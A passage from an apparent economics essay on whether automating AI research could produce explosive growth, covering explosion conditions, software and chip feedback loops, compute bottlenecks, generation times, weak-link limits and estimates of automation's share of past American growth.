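With c = 0.1 and growth of 3% a year, this takes 333 years. If the quantity is already growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, it takes 10 years. So a model can predict a singularity that is centuries away, and its timing depends largely on how fast technology is improving when the loop closes.

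A singularity doesn't require machines to do everything. If they do a share b of research tasks, and equipment and machines together receive a share α of the income from production, the condition is

b / (β × (1−α)) > 1

With β = 3.1, growth accelerates only if α exceeds 68% when machines do all research, or 84% when they do half. Erdil and Besiroglu get the same 68% from their own version of the model. Equipment's share, α, is about 38% today, so even if machines did all research, they would also have to take over nearly half of the production work that people now do.

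This is nearly the same as the condition for acceleration in a Malthusian economy. There, growth accelerated if λ divided by land's share of income was larger than β, because land was the only input that higher output couldn't increase. Today, higher output doesn't increase the number of human workers either. The table assumes λ = 1 and shows how high β can be before growth stops accelerating.

| What machines can do | Highest β that allows acceleration |
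|---|---|
| All research, while output stays in proportion to the number of workers | 1 |
| All research, while equipment keeps its present share of production | 1.6 |
| All research and all production, with resources at 5% of income | 20 |

The economy-wide estimate of β, 3.1, is too high for explosive growth in the first two cases but far below the limit in the third. The argument for explosive growth is therefore much stronger if machines can do nearly all kinds of work than if they can only do research.

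Gradual automation can also raise growth without causing an explosion. Suppose the number of human researchers stays constant, but every 20 years machines take on half of the research tasks that people still do. Twice as many people are then available for each remaining task. Even if research needs every task in fixed proportions, effective research effort doubles every 20 years, which is growth of about 3.5% a year. With β = 3.1, technology grows by 1.1% a year, whereas without automation its growth would slow towards zero.

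Aghion and colleagues are unsure how AI would affect β. Some ideas are hard to find because researchers must first spend years learning what others discovered, and an AI that could absorb much more knowledge might avoid that problem. Other ideas are hard to find because people have already made the easy discoveries. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might replace the fishermen but would not change "what is in the pond".

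### The first two full assessments

Davidson combined these arguments in 2021, while studying whether economics gave any reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI this century. He included the loop through AI systems and the models in which machines replace workers. He also argued, without relying on these models, that growth has increased so much over history that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase.

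Davidson thought explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and thought the same of stagnation. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave explosive growth this century about a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

The economists in the most thorough survey Davidson could find did not expect explosive growth. Every one of them was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey gave them growth figures only from 1900 onwards and did not ask about AI or any other cause of very fast growth, so their answers don't show what they would have expected if machines could replace most workers.

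Erdil and Besiroglu added nine counterarguments in their review and tried to quantify them. They found none decisive, although regulation and scarce inputs such as energy could each matter a great deal. Their estimate is further from Davidson's than it looks, because his 30% assumed that advanced AI would exist, while their even odds allow for the chance that widespread automation never arrives. Since both assessments used much the same growth theory, the gap shows how much these probabilities depend on personal judgment.

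Erdil and Besiroglu also argued that a large one-off gain could be enough. If machines did 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people could concentrate on the other 10%. Assuming the automated tasks could make up for the rest to a moderate degree, output would rise a hundredfold. If that happened within about 17 years, growth would exceed 30% a year, even if it slowed afterwards. They considered this their weakest argument, because nobody knows what share of tasks would remain or how long the change would take.

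The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods. One important limitation is that the simple models treat technology as a single thing. A β of 3.1 for the whole economy is a poor measure of how hard it is to improve computer chips or AI software, the two technologies that determine how much work AI can do.

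### The 2026 explosion condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Anton Korinek and a fourth economist, separates these technologies. Davidson also wrote the 2021 report. The 2026 model has separate values of β for research into AI software, computer chips and everything else. Doubling the number of chips, the power of each chip or the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of AI labour, and the economy buys more chips as output grows.

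Let f be the share of human tasks that AI has taken over in each activity. With λ = 1, growth is explosive if

f(software)/β(software) + f(chips)/β(chips) + f(general research)/(β(general research) × labour's share of income) + f(production) > 1

The general rule in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is to multiply the strengths of the links within each loop, then add the results for all the loops. The sum measures how much further AI labour eventually rises after an initial 1% increase. If the further rise is more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before and growth accelerates. If it is less, each round is smaller and the effect dies away.

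In the software term, AI does a fraction f of the research tasks, so a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by only f%. In the long run, each 1% increase in research effort improves a technology by 1/β%. Software therefore improves by f/β%, and AI labour rises by the same percentage. The chip term works the same way.

The other two terms work through the economy. When AI takes over a share f of the work in production, 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by f%, which pays for f% more chips. The general research term covers inventions outside computing, such as better factories or medicines. Extra research effort improves this technology by f/β%, but output rises by more because part of the gain is invested in equipment, which raises output again. Dividing f/β by labour's share of income, about 62%, accounts for this.

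The table shows how much each term would contribute if AI did all the work in that activity. The β for chips comes from the record of Moore's law, and the β for software comes from estimates of how fast the computation required by AI models has fallen.

| Activity | β | Contribution with all tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1.0 |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.5 |
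| Production | none | 1.0 |

The four contributions add up to about 7.5, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth is explosive once that share passes 1/7.5, or about 13%. The same calculation works when the shares differ.

| Tasks that AI does | Sum |
|---|---|
| 13% of tasks in every activity | 1.0 |
| 17% of software and chip research | 1.02 |
| 20% of chip research only | 1.0 |
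| All software research and nothing else | 1.0 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.3 |

Automating slightly more than 20% of chip research would be enough by itself to restart the acceleration. Automating all software research would bring the economy exactly to the threshold for acceleration, so a small error in the estimate of β for software could change the conclusion about whether a feedback loop within AI software alone could accelerate.

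Chip research has such a large effect because each increase in research effort has improved chips enormously. Automating a task in chip research counts five times as much as automating one in production. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a ratio of about ten, but the condition gives five.) Without the software and chip terms, AI would have to do about 66% of tasks everywhere before growth became explosive. The threshold falls from 66% to 13% entirely because AI improves the technologies it runs on.

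Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the steady growth rate of output. At 8%, the sum is 0.6, so a 1% rise in AI labour leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At 12%, the sum is 0.9 and the total is 10%, because each extra percentage point of automation adds more to the total than the one before.

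### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other activity. The sum is then about 1.3, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The condition determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. Davidson and colleagues point out that just above the threshold, output might take many decades to reach infinity. Output reaches infinity quickly in the simulation partly because AI is already growing so fast at the start. The total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. World output takes more than 20 years to double.

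The six-year figure is not a forecast for the world economy, because the simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research and leaves out tasks that could slow down the others. The feedback effects could also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues stress that an acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then fade as some input runs short. They roughly estimate that the effects in AI research are not yet strong enough to start such an acceleration.

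### Substitution between tasks

The 13% threshold depends mainly on how well a large amount of work on one task can make up for a small amount on another. In the standard Cobb–Douglas formula that Davidson and colleagues use, it can always do so to some degree. If AI does 13% of research tasks and does a thousand times as much work on them, research output rises about 2.5-fold. If it does a million times as much, output rises sixfold, and output can keep rising without limit as AI does more work.

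But the gain is limited if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Under the assumption that Erdil and Besiroglu used for their hundredfold gain, automating 13% of tasks would raise output by at most 32%, however much AI labour there was. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, it could gain at most 15%. Once research reached that limit, more AI labour would add nothing, and the loop would stop until AI learned to do more of the tasks.

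There are two reasons to doubt the more favourable formula, Cobb–Douglas. First, it assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers, is one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy. Second, Aghion and colleagues note that the formula implies faster growth as machines take over more tasks. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but growth in the leading economies has been steady for more than a century.

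Neither reason is conclusive. The estimates describe ordinary machines and workers across the whole economy, and AI might replace researchers more easily than a lathe replaces machinists. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In that case, the automated share has to keep rising quickly rather than pass 13% once, and the forecast depends on how soon AI can do the hardest tasks.

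### The β for chips

Chip research contributes 5.0 of the total of 7.5, entirely because its β is 0.2. The table shows the share of tasks AI would have to do if chips were harder to improve than this β implies.

| β for chips | Everywhere | Software and chip research | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | impossible |

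Even if chips are as hard to improve as technology in general, the threshold for automation everywhere rises by a factor of less than three. The claim that modest automation of chip research would be enough by itself to restart the acceleration is much more sensitive to this assumption.

Moore's law supports a low β for the period it covers, but Trammell and Korinek warn that the calculation assumes chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries. If advances in optics, chemistry or materials contributed, improving chips took more research than the calculation counts, and chips were harder to improve than they appear. AI that automated only the chipmakers' own research would then achieve less than the model implies.

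Moore's law also held only until about 2010. Chips have kept improving in other ways, but a β measured while engineers could reliably shrink transistors may be too low for the years ahead. The β for chips therefore influences the result the most of the three and may be the least likely to hold in future.

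## Can AI research speed itself up without more people or chips?

Building a chip factory takes years, but an AI laboratory can run better software on the chips it already has. If AI did all the research that improves its own software, each improvement would supply more research labour. This software feedback loop could speed up progress even if the laboratory hired nobody and bought no chips. In the explosion condition of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fully automating software research brought the economy exactly to the threshold for acceleration, so small differences in how the loop works could determine whether growth accelerates.

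### Research labour from software

Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then

L = C × A

Putting C × A in place of L in the idea equation gives

New efficiency per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

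If C stays constant, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. The same condition applied to automating research across the whole economy, where λ is only about a third of β. Software has a better chance of meeting it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas seems to rise more slowly there.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

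| λ/β | β | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 11,600 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 4 months |
| 3.6 | 0.28 | 4 days |

The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly it accelerates. With the ratio at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, the tenth doubling takes seven months instead of four.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this model includes growth in the quantity of AI labour but not in its intelligence. Developers could also use the extra labour to make AI more capable, so progress might be faster than the equation implies.

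### Estimates of λ/β for software

The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both rates were fairly steady. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort in AI have both tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would imply ratios from 0.4 to 2.1 if research effort tripled every year.

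The table combines figures from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Software | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.26 (another analysis gives 1.4) | 0.73–2.09 |
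| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that efficiency data alone understate the ratio, because better software can also do things that older software couldn't do at all. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower the ratio again. They cite an overall estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%. The tenth doubling would take 11,600 years at the low end of that range and four days at the high end, so the data hardly constrain the forecast.

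All the language-model data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some software improvements pay off only in larger models. Tadepalli cites a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain that would have helped models of any size. Dividing that smaller gain by the growth in laboratory staff gives a λ/β of about 0.1. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since today's models are large enough to benefit from many scale-dependent ideas. But if laboratories stopped adding chips, future ideas of this kind might be of little use to them.

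### Chips for experiments

AI researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power is fixed, most of the researchers in a laboratory with a million AI researchers might be waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the software loop.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power.

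| Elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour can replace computing power) | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share of research costs > β |
| Below 1 (research needs both) | β below zero |

In the middle case, if labour accounts for a third of research costs, λ/β has to exceed 3. In the last case, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved, which would make progress accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so an elasticity below 1 would effectively rule out a software-only explosion.

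The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during that period. A 1% fall in its relative price went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. The laboratories seemed able to substitute easily between computing power and employees.

They then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run on models nearly as large as the laboratory's largest. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power became cheaper. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

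The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. To estimate the computing power used in research, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed, in effect, that the number of large experiments was constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

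The underlying disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size carry over to the largest models, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed advantage like this speeds up research only once. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments or at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

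Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers plausible ways around the shortage of computing power. It also discusses a second obstacle, the months it could take to train each new generation of AI.

### The time around the loop

The idea equation treats improvement as continuous, so even a tiny gain in software speeds up research immediately. In reality, AI has to design an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the gain can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

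If each loop always takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years. Each makes a finite improvement, so the software can't become infinitely good by any date. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If A starts at 2 and every loop squares it, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion after two and a half years. In the standard equation, where A increases at a rate proportional to a fixed power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date.

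Reaching infinity takes an infinite number of loops in a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. If AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. Generation times can keep shrinking without meeting the first condition. If the loops take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows beyond any limit. The first 83 loops take five years and more than 12,000 fit into the first ten, but no finite period contains infinitely many. The improvements don't have to get larger to meet the second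 condition. Adding one unit per loop is enough, provided the loops shorten quickly enough for their total time to be finite. Otherwise, no rate of improvement produces a singularity.

Some loops already take only seconds, such as AI rewriting the instructions and tools around a fixed model, but the gains from these probably run out soon unless the model itself improves. Designing a better training run takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord considers it very unlikely that these times can fall to zero.

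Even with a minimum generation time, progress could accelerate dramatically. Suppose each loop makes software 50% more efficient and AI gradually cuts the time per loop from six months to a minimum of one. Efficiency would grow 2.25-fold a year at first and about 130-fold a year once loops took one month, until the software approached some limit. A minimum generation time is therefore a reason to distrust dates such as the six years to a singularity in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which doesn't include one. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that progress could become very fast. As Ord notes, even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

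The result also means that a λ/β above 1 today is evidence only that progress is accelerating now. Whether the acceleration continues to infinity depends on returns and generation times at levels of software that nobody has reached.

### Efficiency as population, capability as a ceiling

The idea equation implies that enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would have matched Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of a weak AI would not make up for its lack of ability either. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency, how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

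Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, so they act like population growth for AI labour. But if people still have to do some of the research tasks, those tasks limit how much research gets done. The table shows the most that research could increase if AI labour on the other tasks were unlimited. The first case uses Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, and the second assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions.

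| Share of research tasks AI can do | Ceiling, elasticity of 0.61 | Ceiling, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 130,000 times | 100 times |

Better capability raises the ceiling without adding any AI researchers. If a laboratory has 1,000 people and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, research can at most double, however many tasks AI learns. Growth eventually slows if the number of AI researchers stays constant, just as it does with a constant human population. Acceleration therefore requires both the number of AI researchers and the ceiling to more than double each time cumulative research doubles.

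Tadepalli combined four estimates for efficiency and divided them by the growth in laboratory staff. The result was 1.07, just above the threshold, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon, which the AI evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the remaining human work. By this calculation the ceiling doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of research, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

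The evidence for the capability figure is thin. Only 15 of the tasks behind the 60% were longer than four hours, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Including tasks longer than one hour cuts the 60% to 30%. The ceiling would then double about 1.4 times, still above the threshold, but also assuming fixed proportions between tasks would reduce the 1.4 to about 0.5.

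When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result is right, progress might not accelerate even when both conditions hold.

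### Measurements inside AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers were using $23,000 worth of computing power a day on coding agents.

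These results measure the share of tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability. They don't give λ or β, because a completed task may add a lot or nothing to the quality of the next model. But the success rates are uneven, and if the agents keep failing at some kinds of work, people will spend more of their time on that work, and it will limit how much AI can speed up research.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which human researchers and Claude, the company's AI model, made decisions about AI research. The model available in April 2026 did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Better decisions let researchers learn more from experiments on the same chips. Continued improvement would weaken the argument that a fixed amount of computing power would stop the loop, but the comparison doesn't measure how much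 computing power better decisions save.

Progress has accelerated in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, its 2022 model. OpenAI tested how well each model predicted a fixed sample of the company's own computer code that was not in their training data. The average error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

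A working feedback loop would produce faster improvement, but the curve alone can't be used to estimate λ or β, because errors fall when a laboratory uses more computing power as well as when it writes better software. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that involves no feedback from AI. In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. This would produce a burst like the one in the data, and then progress would slow again. Nine months of data are too few to rule that out.

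Prediction errors also miss much of what makes AI useful for research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own pretraining record, notes that these errors don't depend on the later stage of training, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader indexes of AI ability show no matching break in trend. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

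METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found the speed-up much larger than expected, and took it as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate by itself. That caution seems right, because researchers can work several times faster while each further improvement in AI still adds too little to sustain the acceleration.

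The cause of Anthropic's faster progress is also disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to be the cause. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models doubled in a similar way in late 2025, which may be because the company adopted the same training method later.

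### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this loop directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, when the company's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that is true, and AI made no difference to their productivity at the start, the gain is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% needed.

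The 9% average is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and staff time is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by less than fourfold. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If the first eight points made staff only 10% more productive in total, the next eight would have had to add more than 17% per point to reach fourfold, which is above the threshold. So the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself over the period as a whole, but it may have been close to doing so by the end.

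An acceleration could also be temporary because AI improves some parts of the software much faster than others. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power. If AI made one of them need almost none, the total would fall by about half, and further progress on that step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations, particularly where AI can easily check its own results.

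### From better AI to better technology

Faster progress in AI software matters for economic growth only if it speeds up research in other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Their main reason is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's.

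The idea equation shows how much growth this would take. If research effort grew by 4.3% a year for a century, as it has in the United States, the total would be about 1,600 times this year's effort. Fitting that into ten years would take an average of 160 times today's effort. Starting from today's level, effort would have to double every year. These figures assume λ = 1 but hold for any β, because the same ideas have to be found whether it takes a century or a decade. If λ were 0.5, so that much of the extra effort was wasted, effort would have to multiply by about 2.8 each year.

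Doubling every year does not require the software loop to accelerate. The computing power of AI chips has recently been doubling in less than a year, so steady growth in chips could be enough if it lasted ten years and AI could do every kind of research as well as people. The second condition is harder to meet because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, whereas new medicines and materials need physical tests. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, without improving much at the broader abilities that most of the economy needs.

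A century of progress in ten years would also fall short of explosive growth on its own. At the rate that β = 3.1 implies, technology becomes about four times as advanced in a century. To do this in a decade, it would have to grow by about 15% a year. If investment kept pace, output would grow by a little over 20% a year, still below the 30% threshold.

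## What could keep growth slow even with automated research?

The 13% threshold for explosive growth that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculated assumes that plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others, but often it can't. Suppose a bakery has 30 workers, ten mixing dough, ten baking and ten delivering, and each group can handle 100 loaves a day. The bakery buys a machine that can mix dough for a million loaves. If the ten mixers go home, sales stay at 100. If five move to baking and five to delivery, sales rise to 150. If a machine then takes over the baking, all 30 people can deliver, and sales rise to 300. The number of workers limits sales until machines make the deliveries too.

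Delivery is a weak link here, a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits output, no matter how productive the other tasks become. The first machine adds 50 loaves a day and the second adds 150, so most of the benefit comes late, as the last weak links disappear.

Kremer, who built the population model, also wrote a well-known theory of weak links. It is named after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains. Single jobs have weak links as well. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are more of them today and they earn more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this by pointing out that radiologists do much more than read scans. (This is Charles Jones,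 who proposed the idea equation.)

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. In the bakery it is zero, because a loaf needs the same amount of mixing however cheap mixing becomes. At an elasticity of one, buyers use just enough more of the cheaper input to keep its share of their spending constant. Below one, the input's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, even though buyers use more of it.

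Computers seem to fit the last case. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The fall suggests an elasticity below one. But the share also rises whenever computers take over new kinds of work, as may have happened in the 1990s, so its changes don't reflect the elasticity alone.

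Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Studies of the elasticity between machines and labour overall give averages or ranges between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also include firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines, which their model counts separately.

### What unlimited software would be worth

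Suppose AI made some part of the economy infinitely productive. If that part now accounts for a share s of output, and σ is the elasticity between tasks, total output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy about 2% richer. Jones uses this 2% gain in talks as a general illustration of weak links, but it holds only at that elasticity. At 0.3 the gain is less than 1%, and at one it is infinite.

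| What becomes unlimited | Gain if σ = 0.2 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Office and other mental work, at a third of output | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| The same, at half of output | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti put mental work's share of output at one third, which is half of what workers earn. Conversable Economist quotes a later calculation by Jones in which output rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs. That result is consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2.

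The economy would probably gain more than these estimates. The formula holds the output of every other task constant, so it treats the displaced office workers, like the bakery's mixers, as if they stopped working. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the 19% gain in the second row would become about 48%, even with no extra machines. Spread over 20 years, that would add about two percentage points to yearly growth, roughly doubling the present rate in the United States. The software figure covers only what software does now. Better software could also take over work that accountants or designers do today, which the 2% doesn't include.

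### How much past growth came from automation

Erdil and Besiroglu complained that many objections to explosive growth lack numbers. Jones and Tonetti quantify this one by working out how automation affected American growth after 1950.

In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A machine takes over when its cost falls to the worker's, so the firm saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, if the machine keeps improving faster than people do.

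To apply the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that looks up sources and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as fitting windscreens in a car factory. They then asked how automated each task was at roughly ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

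Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, excluding the effect of better education. According to the calculation, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Machines received about 35% of income, and 35% of 3.6 is about 1.3 points, enough to account for all of the growth. People's improvement at their tasks and every other source of productivity growth together contributed about −0.1 points a year.

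Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same speed but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, but the other two thirds would have limited output. At least 87% of productivity growth would have been lost. The losses were smaller in individual industries, at 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail trade and 20% in computers, partly because the calculations for those industries stop automation in 1987 rather than 1950.

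The 87% figure is sensitive to its inputs. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, which means productivity would have declined without new automation. ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks is a larger worry. If the true rate was half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and only a few per cent of growth could then be attributed to automation with any confidence. In the January version of their paper, which put the lost growth at "essentially all", Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key weak link in the results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The estimates differ partly because of how they define automation's contribution, since switching a task from person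 to machine adds nothing to growth at the moment of the switch.

If the finding is roughly right, it supports slow growth less clearly than the paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, suggests. Computers became 100 million times more powerful but did little for tasks that people still performed. AI could be different because it can take over many more kinds of task, and on Jones and Tonetti's evidence, most growth came from machines taking over tasks.

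### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add the idea equation, with λ = 1 and β = 3. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, so machines take over research tasks to the same extent as production tasks. New ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation and then to more ideas.

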